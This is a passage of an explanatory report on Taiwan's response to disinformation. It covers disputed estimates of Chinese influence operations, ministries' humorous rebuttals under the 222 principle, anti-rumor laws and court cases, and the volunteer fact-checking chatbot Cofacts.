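# Taiwan's "humor over rumor" policy, Cofacts and the Taiwan FactCheck Center

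## The rumors Taiwan faces and how many come from China

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gave the name "humor over rumor" to the practice of officials quickly answering false stories with jokes that contain the correct facts. Tang has promoted it abroad as a way to fight disinformation without censorship. Volunteers and professional fact-checkers are also part of Taiwan's wider response. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, does try to influence what people there believe, but the published figures don't directly show how much of the false information in Taiwan comes from China.

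Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false information spread deliberately to achieve an aim; Tang adds that it must be harmful. An information operation is an organized effort, often by a state, to shape opinion, and its content can be entirely true. An analyst explained in one of the 16 interviews for Schneider's *Fabricating the Facts* (2026) that a network of fake accounts can push true content just as well as false content.

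### Two camps and their media

The political divide goes back to 1949, when the Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, lost the Chinese civil war and moved its government to Taiwan, while the Communists founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing. The PRC has never governed Taiwan but calls it an inseparable part of its territory and does not rule out force. Taiwan's two main parties differ mainly over how to deal with this. The KMT and its allies, the "blue" camp, favor closer ties with the mainland. The "green" camp around the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, stresses a separate Taiwanese identity and regards integration as a threat. Most voters are less divided. According to surveys Kao cites in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (2026), about two-thirds of citizens identify as Taiwanese rather than Chinese, most prefer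 the status quo to either unification or independence, and some 40 percent had no party leaning before the 2020 election.

The largest broadcasters and newspapers side with one camp or the other. The best-known on the blue side is the China Times group, which Tsai Eng-meng, a Taiwanese billionaire with large business interests in China, bought in 2008. He said openly that his aim was to promote PRC-friendly views. Former staff and media scholars have since alleged that the group takes editorial instructions from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office. A fact-checker told Schneider that DPP voters greatly overestimate how much KMT voters want unification, and that KMT voters greatly overestimate how much DPP voters want independence. People readily believe rumors that confirm these prejudices.

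Many rumors spread on LINE, Taiwan's most used private messaging app. Relatives and neighbors forward texts and images in closed chats that ministries and researchers can't see. Ordering rumors taken down would also be politically sensitive. The KMT ruled under martial law until 1987, jailing its critics and controlling the press, and a government that removes posts today invites comparison with that period.

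Three groups answer these rumors. Ministries publish quick rebuttals, which Tang championed as minister without portfolio from 2016 and as the first minister of digital affairs from 2022 to 2024. Volunteers from g0v ("gov-zero"), a community that builds open-source civic software, started Cofacts in 2016. Its users forward suspicious messages to a chatbot, and other volunteers write replies. Professional fact-checkers work at nonprofits such as the Taiwan FactCheck Center, founded in 2018.

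### The diplomat in Osaka

In September 2018, Typhoon Jebi flooded Kansai International Airport, near Osaka, and stranded thousands of travelers, including several Taiwanese. A story spread that the PRC's consulate had rescued stranded Taiwanese while Taiwan's own office in Osaka did nothing. The office's head, Su Chii-cherng, faced growing abuse for days and died by suicide in the middle of the month. Schneider writes that Su blamed the news stories in a note, and that the Japanese government only later established that they were false. Su's widow has disputed that the stories were the reason and pointed to the treatment Su expected from superiors at the foreign ministry.

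China was blamed at first. Its news sites had carried the flattering version of the evacuation, and many foreign accounts cited the case as an example of deadly Chinese disinformation. In December 2019, prosecutors in Taipei charged two Taiwanese over posts that abused the Osaka office. One was an online campaigner with ties to the DPP, the party that most often warns of Chinese disinformation. The prosecutors said the posts served to draw anger away from Taiwan's chief representative in Tokyo, a former DPP premier. A court later convicted both of insulting a public office. The charge did not concern who invented the rescue story, so the verdict does not clear China.

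The source of such a rumor can mean who made it up, who first posted it in Taiwan, who paid to spread it, or which broadcaster repeated it without checking. Identifying one of these does not identify the others.

Russia is also suspected of spreading rumors in Taiwan. In late 2023, two months before a general election, posts claimed that the government was letting in 100,000 Indian men, and commenters predicted a wave of sexual assaults. The China Times picked up the story. Many posts used strikingly similar wording, so officials suspected fake accounts or paid commenters. Analysts who spoke to Schneider suspected Russian involvement because Russian outlets spread the story quickly and because it fit a Russian pattern of using online accounts to bring local people out to protest.

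### Where the figures come from

The largest figure in circulation comes from the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency. In October 2026 the Bureau told lawmakers that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of "disputed or false" information online in the first nine months of the year. That was about 48 percent more than the figure of just over 1.69 million a year earlier, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The Bureau said official Chinese media launch narratives that troll accounts and public relations firms then amplify. Beijing has previously denied spreading disinformation and interfering in Taiwanese elections.

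The Chinese term translated as "disputed" means something like "controversial messages", a wider class than false ones, and the Bureau decides both which messages belong in it and which count as Chinese. The total measures the number of items, not how many people read them, so ten thousand copies of an ignored post could outweigh a rumor that half the country has heard. A rise may reflect more posting, more diligent collecting, or both. Facebook accounted for nearly 70 percent of the items, and the share of the text platform Threads doubled, according to SETN's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警：「臉書飆近7成、Threads翻倍」成主戰場*, but the Bureau can count only what it can see, and closed LINE chats are hard for anyone to see.

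Another often-repeated claim, that Taiwan is the country most exposed to false information from abroad, comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks experts on each country how often foreign governments use social media to spread false or misleading information there, and uses a statistical model to turn their answers into a score. Taiwan has repeatedly scored worst. The experts are not asked about China specifically, and alarming news coverage may influence their answers, so the ranking is best treated as a measure of informed opinion rather than a count of false posts.

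Shortly before the local elections of November 28, 2026, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, the platform's owner. *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives their reasoning. Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. Of 2,400 that one government report analyzed, 74 percent listed China as their location, around 25 percent gave none and 1 percent listed Russia. They fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers. This is decent evidence that somebody created them in bulk. There is little evidence that they influenced anyone, since Meta, which removed them, replied that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. Yet one official described accounts that post about fortune-telling for a while, then attack the government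 and say they are too disappointed to vote. Officials may have caught most of the flagged accounts before anyone used them, or this official may have meant other accounts. A separate list of some 260 accounts is stronger evidence of influence, since these had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, with 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions.

The BBC's fact-checking team and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese outlet, found that one network had published more than 500 fake videos against the DPP within a year, according to 洪 (2026) in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, on the news site Newtalk. Most bore the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 the videos had drawn tens of millions of views, over half of them in the four months before the vote. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor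 of Taipei and a longtime critic of Beijing, on a man taking drugs. Others claimed that President Lai Ching-te held a US green card and would flee a war.

Several clues together make a Chinese operation likely, though they do not show who ordered it. Some accounts had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that the National Security Bureau had accused before. Supposedly Taiwanese users sometimes wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Many accounts gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong, and they posted mostly during working hours. The posting hours are the weakest evidence, since Taiwan and China share a time zone and a hired team in Taipei would keep the same hours.

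Platforms can identify the source of rumors more reliably because they see payment and connection data. In March 2026, Meta reported that it had disrupted a network originating in China whose operators used Taiwanese proxy addresses to pass as locals, criticized the ruling party and spent about $15,000 on advertisements, partly in Chinese yuan (Jao, 2026, *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*). Operators also sometimes expose themselves by mistake. A research team under the political scientist Austin Wang found part of an AI prompt in the editing history of a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles for clicks. The prompt was for a text of at most 500 words in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience, and somebody had deleted it within two minutes.

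After the 2026 vote, the research group Doublethink Lab published its own analysis of suspected China-linked Threads accounts. Most of the accounts criticized the DPP, and posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). This seems inconsistent with Meta's remark about accounts without followers, unless the two sets of accounts hardly overlap. The DPP was the main target, but it also has the most to gain from alleging interference. SETN's *從假帳號到跨海恐嚇威脅 民進黨中國部警告境外勢力介選嚴重危害民主* reports that the party's China department alleged grave interference, including threats against candidates.

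This evidence shows that Chinese operations exist and that some reach large audiences. It does not show what share of Taiwan's rumors come from China, because none of the figures is measured against the total number of rumors. Estimating that share would require taking a representative sample of the rumors in circulation, including those in LINE chats, and tracing each to its source.

### What pro-Beijing news did to voters

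Views don't necessarily translate into votes either. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified several Chinese operations after the 2024 presidential election and judged that they probably had minimal impact on the result. This was an expert assessment, whereas Kao ran an experiment, but on a different kind of influence.

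Four weeks before the 2020 election, Kao surveyed 2,077 adults and randomly assigned those who did not already follow the China Times to three groups. Half got access to a website with the group's real political news, 20 percent got a placebo site with its entertainment news, and the rest got nothing. Anyone who averaged three minutes a day on the site for two weeks earned about five US dollars extra. Kao measured support for Han Kuo-yu, the KMT candidate whom Beijing implicitly preferred. Between this survey and a second one, his support rose by 20.3 percentage points among those assigned to political news, 7.7 points in the control group and 8.7 in the placebo group. Compared with the control and placebo groups combined, assignment to the political site added 12.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.0 to 18.3), even though many people assigned to it never opened it. Views of the PRC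 also improved slightly.

Nonpartisan and PRC-friendly voters moved toward Han, but PRC-skeptical voters did not. There is some evidence that the articles backfired among the skeptical voters and worsened their view of both Han and the PRC. The effect also varied with attention to politics. Estimates in the appendix to *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* range from about 31 points among the least attentive participants to roughly zero among the most attentive.

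These effects are large for a few minutes of news a day, but there are reasons to discount them. Fewer than half of the participants came back for the second survey. When Kao assumed that the dropouts had not changed their views, the effects shrank but stayed positive. Han was also an unusual candidate who had left many KMT voters undecided. Kao roughly estimates that the China Times website added 1.7 points to Han's share in the real election, which Han lost by more than 18 points, but this estimate uses web traffic from five years later. Most importantly, participants read legal articles under the newspaper's own name, so the experiment did not test anonymous rumors, fake accounts or deepfakes, and its percentages do not apply to the Bureau's 2.5 million items. It is still good evidence that sustained, slanted news can sway uncommitted voters in Taiwan.

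### The dispute over blaming Beijing

Security officials and many analysts see a sustained foreign campaign, and the evidence favors their view that one exists. Wang told Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, that China-based content farms normally post about topics such as health and switch to Chinese political narratives when needed. The team saw such a shift just before the 2022 and 2024 elections. The campaign's aim also seems to have changed. One of Schneider's interviewees recalled that the operators once tried to make people like China, but said they now settle for turning Taiwanese against the United States and Japan and creating chaos.

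Analysts told Schneider that the fake accounts they link to the PRC mostly amplify what the KMT already says against the DPP. Chinese state media do the same openly. During Chinese military drills in December 2025, a Communist Party news outlet posted a 51-second clip of the Taiwanese opposition leader Cheng Li-wun accusing Lai of dragging the island toward ruin. The clip soon appeared on Facebook and YouTube, as Malay Mail (2026) reported with data from the Taipei research group IORG. Labeling it "Chinese disinformation" would be inaccurate because, although a foreign outlet promoted it, the clip shows a Taiwanese politician lawfully expressing her opinion.

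Critics say the DPP does this on purpose. Two of Schneider's interviewees accused green politicians of using the charge of disinformation to discredit opponents, and one complained of asking for evidence and never getting any. Both are political opponents of the party, and their complaint doesn't weaken Meta's data, but the Osaka case gives it some support. So does the police record from the 2026 campaign, in which judicial authorities were investigating 193 Taiwanese suspects by mid-November. Asked whether the election disinformation came from China, a senior police official said this was hard to determine because the perpetrators hide their tracks with virtual private networks. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Analysis of Chinese-language False Information Trends*, on the first half of 2025, also places the period's rumors in the context of both Chinese military pressure and the fight between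 Lai's government and a legislature in which the KMT holds more seats than the DPP.

Schneider worries that talk of enemies, battlefields and cognitive warfare adds fear to an already fearful debate, and that it may drive people who sincerely hold pro-China views toward the actual adversary. Schneider concedes that China's military does plan in these terms and that analysts who use them can better anticipate its tactics. Schneider bases the argument on interviews and did not measure whether war language polarizes people. In Kao's study, China Times articles persuaded people even though each carried the outlet's name. Among those who read them, PRC-friendly participants were much less likely than skeptics to regard the outlet as "red media", the Taiwanese term for news under Beijing's influence. Warnings about Chinese origin may therefore convince mainly people who are already wary. The political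 scientists Bauer and Wilson have tested such warnings directly.

Many of the fact-checkers Schneider interviewed were reluctant to guess who was behind a rumor or said its origin was irrelevant to their work. Some feared that naming a culprit would make people on the other side reject the correction.

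## How ministries answer a rumor with a joke

Officials can answer a rumor without knowing who started it, but the answer has to be correct, early and worth forwarding. Taiwan's government began preparing for this in 2017, when it added pages that "clarify" controversial information to its websites, according to *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (foreign information manipulation and interference) (Yu, 2024). In December 2018 a cabinet task force announced that the government would detect, debunk, contain and punish disinformation. Humor over rumor is a way of debunking. The punishments are the main reason to doubt Tang's claim that Taiwan counters disinformation without censorship.

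### From rumor to reply

Each ministry answers rumors about its own field. According to a 2022 inquiry by the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, an 11-year-old photo upset the market in 2018 by misleading people into believing that farmers were dumping bananas in large numbers. The agriculture ministry would answer a story like that. To spot such stories, several agencies pay private companies to monitor public opinion, probably by searching for keywords. Tang told the Committee to Protect Journalists in *Q&A* (2019) that people who spread disinformation usually test variants on a small audience first, which gives ministries time to notice. Ministries often miss rumors that grow in encrypted chats.

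The ministry then checks the claim. The disease control agency was responsible for checking rumors about Covid-19, according to the government note *臺灣疫情假訊息之應處* (2020). The agency was also supposed to pass false claims to the police, so the same check could lead to a joke, a criminal case or both.

Next, a small team writes the reply. Tang has described teams of five people with different skills in every ministry and compared them to a standup comedian's writers. According to Quartz, Tang told a TED audience in 2020 that some agencies had hired professional comedians. Schneider learned from interviews that ministries keep templates for rebuttals, some of which use memes and self-deprecating humor.

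Finally, the ministry posts the reply. The president, the premier and other leaders share it on LINE and Facebook and ask their followers to pass it on. Journalists can use the picture or clip in their reports. Tang told CPJ that a reply is hopeless if it comes more than six hours after the rumor, and admitted that the work is exhausting.

The cabinet can't answer every rumor this way. The Control Yuan counted 256 cabinet notices and clarifications between December 2020 and December 2021, or about five a week. In June 2021, during Taiwan's first large Covid-19 outbreak, investigators recorded 1,864 suspected false messages. Many were probably copies or variants, and individual ministries may have published further replies, but officials still have to choose which rumors to answer.

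### The 222 principle

Premier Su Tseng-chang proposed the 222 principle in July 2019 as a rule of thumb for these replies. According to Yu, it called for a title of up to 20 characters, a text of up to 200 (a short paragraph in Chinese) and two images, all within an hour. Tang usually explains the "triple two" differently, as two pictures within two hours, each with fewer than 200 characters. In August 2025 the government announced a version that adds video, according to Schneider.

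| Version | Time | Text | Images and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier Su, July 2019 | 1 hour | Title of 20 characters, text of 200 | 2 images |
| Tang | 2 hours | Under 200 characters per picture | 2 images |
| Government, August 2025 | No time limit among the three "twos" | 200 characters | 2 images, 2 minutes of video |

Schneider reports that agencies have a formal deadline of 24 hours to respond, so the one or two hours that Tang mentions abroad are a target. In 2019 Tang estimated that the interior ministry took perhaps 60 minutes on average and the health ministry perhaps 70, and said that the ministries competed to be faster. Tang gave these rough figures in conversation and did not publish a log of response times with them.

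An education ministry guide, *澄清稿要點*, explains how civil servants should apply the 222 principle. It tells them to put the main point first, make only one point at a time, write as if to a good friend and avoid the classical particles common in official documents. It also recommends the design website Canva and eight sources of free pictures. The guide calls for empathy but not for jokes, so a ministry can follow the 222 principle, which is a rule about short, clear writing, without being funny.

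### The toilet-paper rumor

In February 2020, after the government had greatly increased face mask production, a rumor spread that Taiwan would run short of toilet paper because masks used the same raw materials. People began to hoard toilet paper.

The government replied with a picture of Premier Su shaking his backside and the caption "We only have one pair of buttocks." The Mandarin words for "stockpile" (囤) and "buttocks" (臀) sound the same, as Tang explained in *Remarks at the EU DisinfoLab Annual Conference*, a speech published by Tang's government office, PDIS. A table in the picture showed that the material for toilet paper came from South America and the material for masks came from Taiwan, so anyone who forwarded the joke also forwarded the correction. Tang thought it important that the premier made fun of himself rather than the shoppers, and said people shared the picture because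 there was no malice in it.

The meme may well have helped stop the hoarding, but it's unclear how much. Its fame shows only that many people saw it. Quartz reported that humor over rumor had "effectively quashed" misinformation about Covid-19, but the article relied on Tang's TED talk, and neither gives sales figures or compares people who saw the meme with people who didn't. Panic buying also tends to end by itself once cupboards are full and shops have restocked.

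Tang also said that officials later traced the rumor to a toilet-paper retailer who wanted to sell more. A Taiwanese law article, *Spreading Rumors of Infectious Diseases*, likewise blames people who profited from the panic and examines which laws they may have broken. If Tang is right, the rumor behind the policy's most famous success had no connection to Beijing, although Tang presents the policy as a defense against Beijing.

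The health ministry also used humor in ordinary public health advice. From February 2020 its posts featured Zongchai, a Shiba Inu who told people to stay three dogs apart indoors and two outdoors. Most of these posts did not answer a rumor.

### Does humor correct false beliefs?

Tang argues that conspiracy theories spread through outrage and that nobody can feel joy and outrage about the same thing at once. Tang adds that if people see the rumor and the joke on the same day, after a night's sleep they will associate the subject with the joke. Tang also warns against calling a rumor vicious or harmful in a rebuttal, which is known in Taiwan as "slapping the face". Tang says research shows that this reinforces what believers already think, which researchers call a backfire effect.

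Boukes and Hameleers (2022), in *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, tested humorous corrections in a preregistered experiment with 849 participants. They used a false article claiming that crime was rising, which in one version also carried an anti-immigration message. They compared a regular fact-check, a satirical one in the style of parody news, and no fact-check. Both fact-checks were equally effective at making people agree less with the false claims and find the article less credible.

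This is evidence against a general backfire effect, and Boukes and Hameleers cite earlier large studies that didn't find one either. It doesn't fully refute Tang, since a sober fact-check needn't shame anybody. The results also offer some support for humor, because the satirical fact-check worked whether or not people already agreed with it, while the regular one worked especially well on those who did. However, neither reduced hostility between the two sides, and satire increased it among people who agreed with the fact-check, which is a drawback in a society as divided as Taiwan's.

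Two older experiments they summarize also found mixed results for humor. Young and colleagues found in 2018 that videos corrected misinformation better than a written article, but funny videos did no better than serious ones. If this holds in Taiwan, the pictures and clips that the 222 principle requires may matter more than the jokes. Vraga and colleagues found in 2019 that people dismissive of the issue found corrections based on logic more credible, while humorous corrections worked better on people convinced by the false information.

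Taiwan's replies are closer in format to the memes that Huang and Yoon tested in *Designing effective disinformation corrections*. One experiment dealt with disinformation about plastic recycling and the other with e-cigarettes, where people already knew that the industry was behind the false claims. For e-cigarettes, memes made people like the message more and increased their intention to change their behavior. For recycling, memes helped only when they combined an attack on the source with a factual refutation. The toilet-paper meme, with its table of raw materials, would meet this condition. But Huang and Yoon report attitudes and intentions, not whether people stopped believing the false claim.

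None of these experiments took place in Taiwan. In her Leiden University master's thesis, *From Public Administration to Memes*, Chiang (2024) studied Taiwanese ministries but measured only engagement. She found 34 memes on the ministries' Facebook pages in the first three months of 2024. The interior ministry used memes in over a third of its posts, while the health ministry, which had by far the most followers, posted one. Among the comments Facebook ranked most relevant, 20 agreed with the message, 20 played along with the joke and 7 disagreed. Most of these memes probably advertised policies rather than answering rumors, and Facebook's ranking may favor friendly comments. The thesis is good evidence that some Taiwanese enjoy the memes, but it can't show that the memes correct false beliefs.

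On this evidence, humor is worth using when it gets people to look at a correction they would otherwise scroll past. There is little reason to think it makes the correction more convincing, and a ministry with no good joke should publish the facts without one.

### Warning people in advance

In 2019, Tang compared quick replies to a vaccine because most people would see the correction before the rumor. This is close to prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it. In the later speech published by PDIS, Tang put more weight on teaching people how media are made, and called this a longer-lasting vaccine than takedowns. Tang prefers the term "media competence" to "media literacy" because it describes people as producers as well as readers.

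Tang has since extended the idea to deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Someone who knows how easily software can copy a politician's face should be slower to believe a shocking video. Unlike a joke that answers one rumor, a general warning can cover thousands of videos that no ministry has time to answer. The drawback is that a politician caught on a real video can claim that it is fake.

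Ten days before the local elections of November 2026, the police listed six common types of election rumor, including invented polls, false voting information and stories of vote rigging, and said that some used AI-generated video. They advised people to look for the original of any graphic that carried a ministry's or a news outlet's name, or to ask the Taiwan FactCheck Center or Cofacts, as 張 (2026) reported in *選舉倒數10天！假訊息案件激增 刑事局公布6大常見選舉假訊息*. The advice about graphics is sensible. A standard format makes official memes easy to recognize but also easy to forge, and the Control Yuan describes attackers who altered official rebuttals to make true government messages look like rumors.

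### Judging rumors about oneself

A ministry that answers a rumor about its own work is a party to the dispute. Tang replies that only harm to the public counts, and that a story which merely harms a minister's image is "just good journalism." This is a good principle, but the ministry decides which stories to treat as harmful. Yu, whose research group IORG studies information operations, therefore urges officials never to confuse an official clarification with a fact-check. Several of Schneider's interviewees agreed that debunking needs neutral third parties. An official reply is still useful when the ministry has facts that nobody else has, such as where the pulp comes from, but it is weak evidence when the ministry's competence is in question.

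Critics also see the replies as publicity for the ruling DPP, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Before the 2024 presidential election, the DPP reposted on its own page a cabinet press briefing in which Premier Chen Chien-jen asked ministries to answer false information quickly so that nobody would misunderstand or smear the government's work. The cabinet's spokesperson then accused "Mayor Hou", the KMT's presidential candidate, of spreading rumors to help his campaign. Some of the accusations against the government may well have been false, but a state spokesperson was attacking an opposition candidate in the name of fighting misinformation.

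In a Taiwanese survey that Chiang cites, about a third of respondents had similar doubts, agreeing that the government would use memes to obscure important information about its policies. Nearly half said that memes made the message more memorable. Chiang sees it as a benefit that memes make ministries more likeable, but the critics object to this. The toilet-paper meme is less open to their criticism because it made the premier look silly and its facts were easy to check.

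### "Without censorship"

Tang told the EU DisinfoLab conference that Taiwan had contained false information about the pandemic "without censorship or top-down 'takedowns'." Ministries do mostly answer posts instead of ordering platforms to delete them, but people who spread false statements can face heavy penalties, several of which the legislature introduced or raised in 2019 and 2020.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
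|---|---|---|
| Social Order Maintenance Act | Rumors that can disturb public peace | 3 days' detention or a fine of NT$30,000 (about US$1,000) |
| Disaster Prevention and Protection Act | False reports about disasters | 3 years in prison; life if the report causes a death |
| Covid-19 special act (2020) | False claims about the epidemic | 3 years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million, or both |
| Election and Recall Act | False statements meant to sway a local or legislative election | 5 years in prison; 7 if they use deepfakes of a candidate |

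The government's defense is that the courts make the final decision. Tan Tsung-pao (2019), in *危機：一場無聲戰爭*, wrote as a senior cabinet legal official that precise definitions and independent judges would protect free speech. But the rumor clause of the Social Order Maintenance Act, which is still in force, is not precise. In 2018 the interior ministry itself found it too vague to apply properly and proposed replacing it, according to a news report quoted in Cofacts' *內政部通過(假消息)3修正草案,最高處無期徒刑*.

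Judges have often refused to punish people under this clause. In *假訊息與臺灣司法之回應* (2022), Lin Chun-yuan analyzed rulings from 2007 to July 2020 and found that courts at first read it narrowly. As concern grew about disinformation and then the pandemic, they began to disagree about whether people must verify what they share and what counts as disturbing the peace. A citizen reported Lai Ching-te, then vice president, and his campaign spokesperson over a Facebook post about Hou that the platform had labeled false, but the Taipei District Court punished neither (*112年度北秩字第131號*). In 2024 a court in Tainan also let off a man who had reposted a supposed vote-rigging video (*113年度南秩字第10號*).

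The offense can be minor. In a case from July 2025, a man wrote on Threads that Taichung's mayor had refused to hand out surplus tax revenue and that a resident had fallen from a building at dawn. A court fined him NT$3,000 for suggesting that the two events were connected, but the Taipei District Court canceled the fine on appeal (*114年度秩抗字第20號*). These cases show that both politicians and ordinary users get reported, but not how often people escape punishment.

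According to the Control Yuan, prosecutors had received 1,586 criminal cases of alleged false information by early 2022. They indicted people in 91 cases, deferred prosecution in 393 and dropped 1,066, or 67 percent. The Control Yuan concluded that vague laws were failing to deter people and asked for clearer rules. One could equally conclude that prosecutors protect free speech, or that the authorities investigate far too many people, since an investigation can be intimidating even if it ends without charges. Another Control Yuan inquiry examined why police had summoned Su Hung-dah, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, over alleged rumors, and whether the time limit for punishing him had already passed.

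The government has had less success regulating platforms. In 2022 the communications regulator drafted a bill modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act. The KMT called it "internet martial law", many civil society groups also objected, and the government dropped the bill. Schneider's interviewees saw the anti-fraud act of 2024 as a partial substitute because it requires platforms to name a legal representative in Taiwan for fraud cases. One former regulator hoped officials could later use this to hold platforms responsible for disinformation too. An opposition legislator complained that the act already lets agencies have accounts closed without evidence or a way to appeal, and said this had happened to the legislator's own account. This is one politician's story, but it describes the sort of takedown Tang says Taiwan avoids.

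By November 16, 2026, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation that year, compared with 173 for the local elections of 2022. Most had little to do with Beijing's operations. Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) reports that candidates for village or neighborhood chief accounted for 78 of the cases and the mayors' races in the largest cities for only 14, and that about a third of all cases happened offline, mainly through anonymous letters, leaflets and slander. Some of the online material was meant to be funny. According to Chew, a fake film poster showed Taipei's KMT mayor as a gunman out to eliminate his opponents, and his campaign filed a police report and issued an urgent denial.

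By December 3 the total had risen to 316 cases, and police had referred 249 people to prosecutors. Candidates can already ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake and then demand that the platform remove it. 林 (2026) reported in *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* that no such rule covers other false election claims, but that the interior ministry now wants to create one.

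## How Cofacts checks a forwarded message

People can send a dubious message to Cofacts instead of to a ministry or the police. Johnson Liang, a software developer, proposed the project at a g0v hackathon at the end of 2016. The founders told Stempeck (2023), in *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts*, that Liang had been looking up false LINE messages on Google and realized that other people were probably doing the same on their own. In *How Cofacts is Combating Disinformation through Civic Collaboration*, co-founder Billion Lee (2024) traces the project to rumors from Taiwan's debate over same-sex marriage, such as the claim that a child's same-sex partner would inherit the parents' estate.

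The first version added words such as "debunk" to a forwarded message, searched the web and returned the top results, which often came from content farms. The team therefore asked volunteers to write the answers, and Cofacts went online in March 2017. *Kalabalık doğrularsa* (Ballısoy, 2026) reports that Liang had also noticed that MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking service, had hundreds of messages with the same question in its inbox. Cofacts stores each answer so that nobody has to write it twice. In three months around 2018, it received more than 46,000 messages and automatically answered 35,180 of them, about three-quarters.

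### The path of one message

The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee followed g0v from 2014 to 2020. In a manuscript of *Checking Facts by a Bot*, she describes forwarding a message from a circle of friends. The message warned that California was about to legalize marijuana, that shops would hide it in sweets under the name THC, and that anyone who took the sweets to Singapore could face the death penalty.

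The bot searched its database for similar texts and offered two, along with the option "I can't find a matching message." The closest was almost identical but named Canada instead of California. Two volunteers had already answered it, one labeling it "contains misinformation" and the other "not related to fact-checking". The first reply had 169 thumbs-up and four disappointed faces. It explained that Canadian shops need a permit to sell marijuana and that ordinary supermarkets don't sell food containing it. The bot sent this reply with a link to its source, a note that "a kind person" had written it, and advice to read the other replies. It also asked whether the reply was helpful and suggested forwarding the reply to the chat the rumor came from.

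All this took a few clicks, but the answer was about the wrong country. It also didn't address the warning about Singapore, the part a traveler would most need to know.

If nothing in the database matches, the user can submit the message as a new request. It then appears on a public website, and the bot notifies the user through LINE once somebody answers. Cofacts also accepts pictures, audio and video. In 2026 it received a picture of a supposed LINE announcement, and the page for that picture includes a transcript of its text, which makes similar messages easier to find.

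Any registered user can write a reply. Chen (2026) notes in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* that Cofacts doesn't require real names or check anyone's qualifications. During Mei-chun Lee's fieldwork, volunteers chose one of four labels, wrote an explanation of up to 140 characters and added links to their sources. Two of the labels were "contains true information" and "contains personal opinions". The team added the opinion label in August 2017 because volunteers kept finding messages that they disagreed with but couldn't disprove. Anyone who uses it links to other viewpoints instead of evidence.

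At a volunteers' meetup, Mei-chun Lee checked a message claiming that Korean restaurants made vegetables out of chemicals, with a video as proof. A web search turned up the same clips in a news item about food models, the imitation dishes that restaurants display. Finding this and writing the reply took about 20 minutes.

Users then vote on the replies and can explain why one didn't help. Volunteers see these comments and can write a better version, which appears next to the old one.

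### Why Cofacts has no final judge

Cofacts depends on users to forward messages because outsiders can't read LINE chats. The arrangement also suits LINE, which can't give user data to fact-checkers but can let users report messages. The team publishes its code and data under open licenses. Opendream, a Thai nonprofit, runs a local version, and at least two other Taiwanese chatbots have used the database.

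Cofacts says on its home page that there is "no omniscient judge" and that people can determine the truth only by working together. Liang has compared it to Wikipedia, though Wikipedia's editors have to settle on one article, while Cofacts shows competing replies side by side. This helps in Taiwan, where many people distrust any institution that seems close to the other political camp. But people who asked because they couldn't judge a message must then judge the replies. Chen adds that Cofacts doesn't guarantee that any of the replies is accurate.

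Cofacts allows several replies to a message, but users rarely have many to choose from. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, examined 643 requests about rumors that professional fact-checkers had also covered. About 61 percent had received one reply and 28 percent two. In 615 of the 643 cases, all the true-or-false labels agreed.

### Volunteers, money and language models

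According to its home page, Cofacts receives about 250 new messages a week from about 210 people, and fewer than 12 active volunteers help answer them. Chen found the same figures there in April 2025, so they may be out of date. An undated case study by Rights CoLab reports over 650 new messages a week, more than 2,000 registered volunteers and 300,000 chatbot users. In both sources, users appear to far outnumber volunteers.

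Cofacts has no advertising or subscriptions and relies on donations, unpaid work and occasional grants, including one from g0v. In 2023 its core members founded an association, partly to make fundraising easier. In mid-2022 the founders told Stempeck that they had taken no money from the big platforms and were worried about how long the project could last. LINE had helped in other ways, by providing a premium account and free use of its normally expensive function for notifying users. Chen sees no sign that LINE influences the replies, but the service would be much less convenient if LINE withdrew this help.

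Cofacts' bot now uses generative AI to point out suspicious parts of a message and suggest ways to check them, according to 何's report from a 2024 fact-checkers' conference, *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人*. The website shows a similar "preliminary analysis" until a person replies. In 2026, somebody forwarded a claim that LINE now gave non-paying users only an hour to take back a message, and after 57 days no person had replied. The user had wanted Cofacts to find out whether the new rule was real and the source reliable, but the AI analysis advised readers to do this themselves. By contrast, a volunteer confirmed a message about LINE's new paid subscription and linked to the company's announcement (Cofacts, *LINE要付費了*).

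Cofacts is short of people who write replies, so a model that searched for evidence and drafted a reply seems more useful than one that gave general advice to be skeptical. One fact-checker told Schneider that language models could suggest wording, which would make it easier for volunteers to start. Chen reports that the community is developing a tool called cofacts.ai.

### How fast the volunteers are

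Zhao and Naaman's study is the most thorough comparison of Cofacts with professionals, though its data end in 2021. By then Cofacts had more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 replies. Although 1,823 people had answered at least once, one account wrote about 48 percent of all replies and eight others together wrote about 33 percent.

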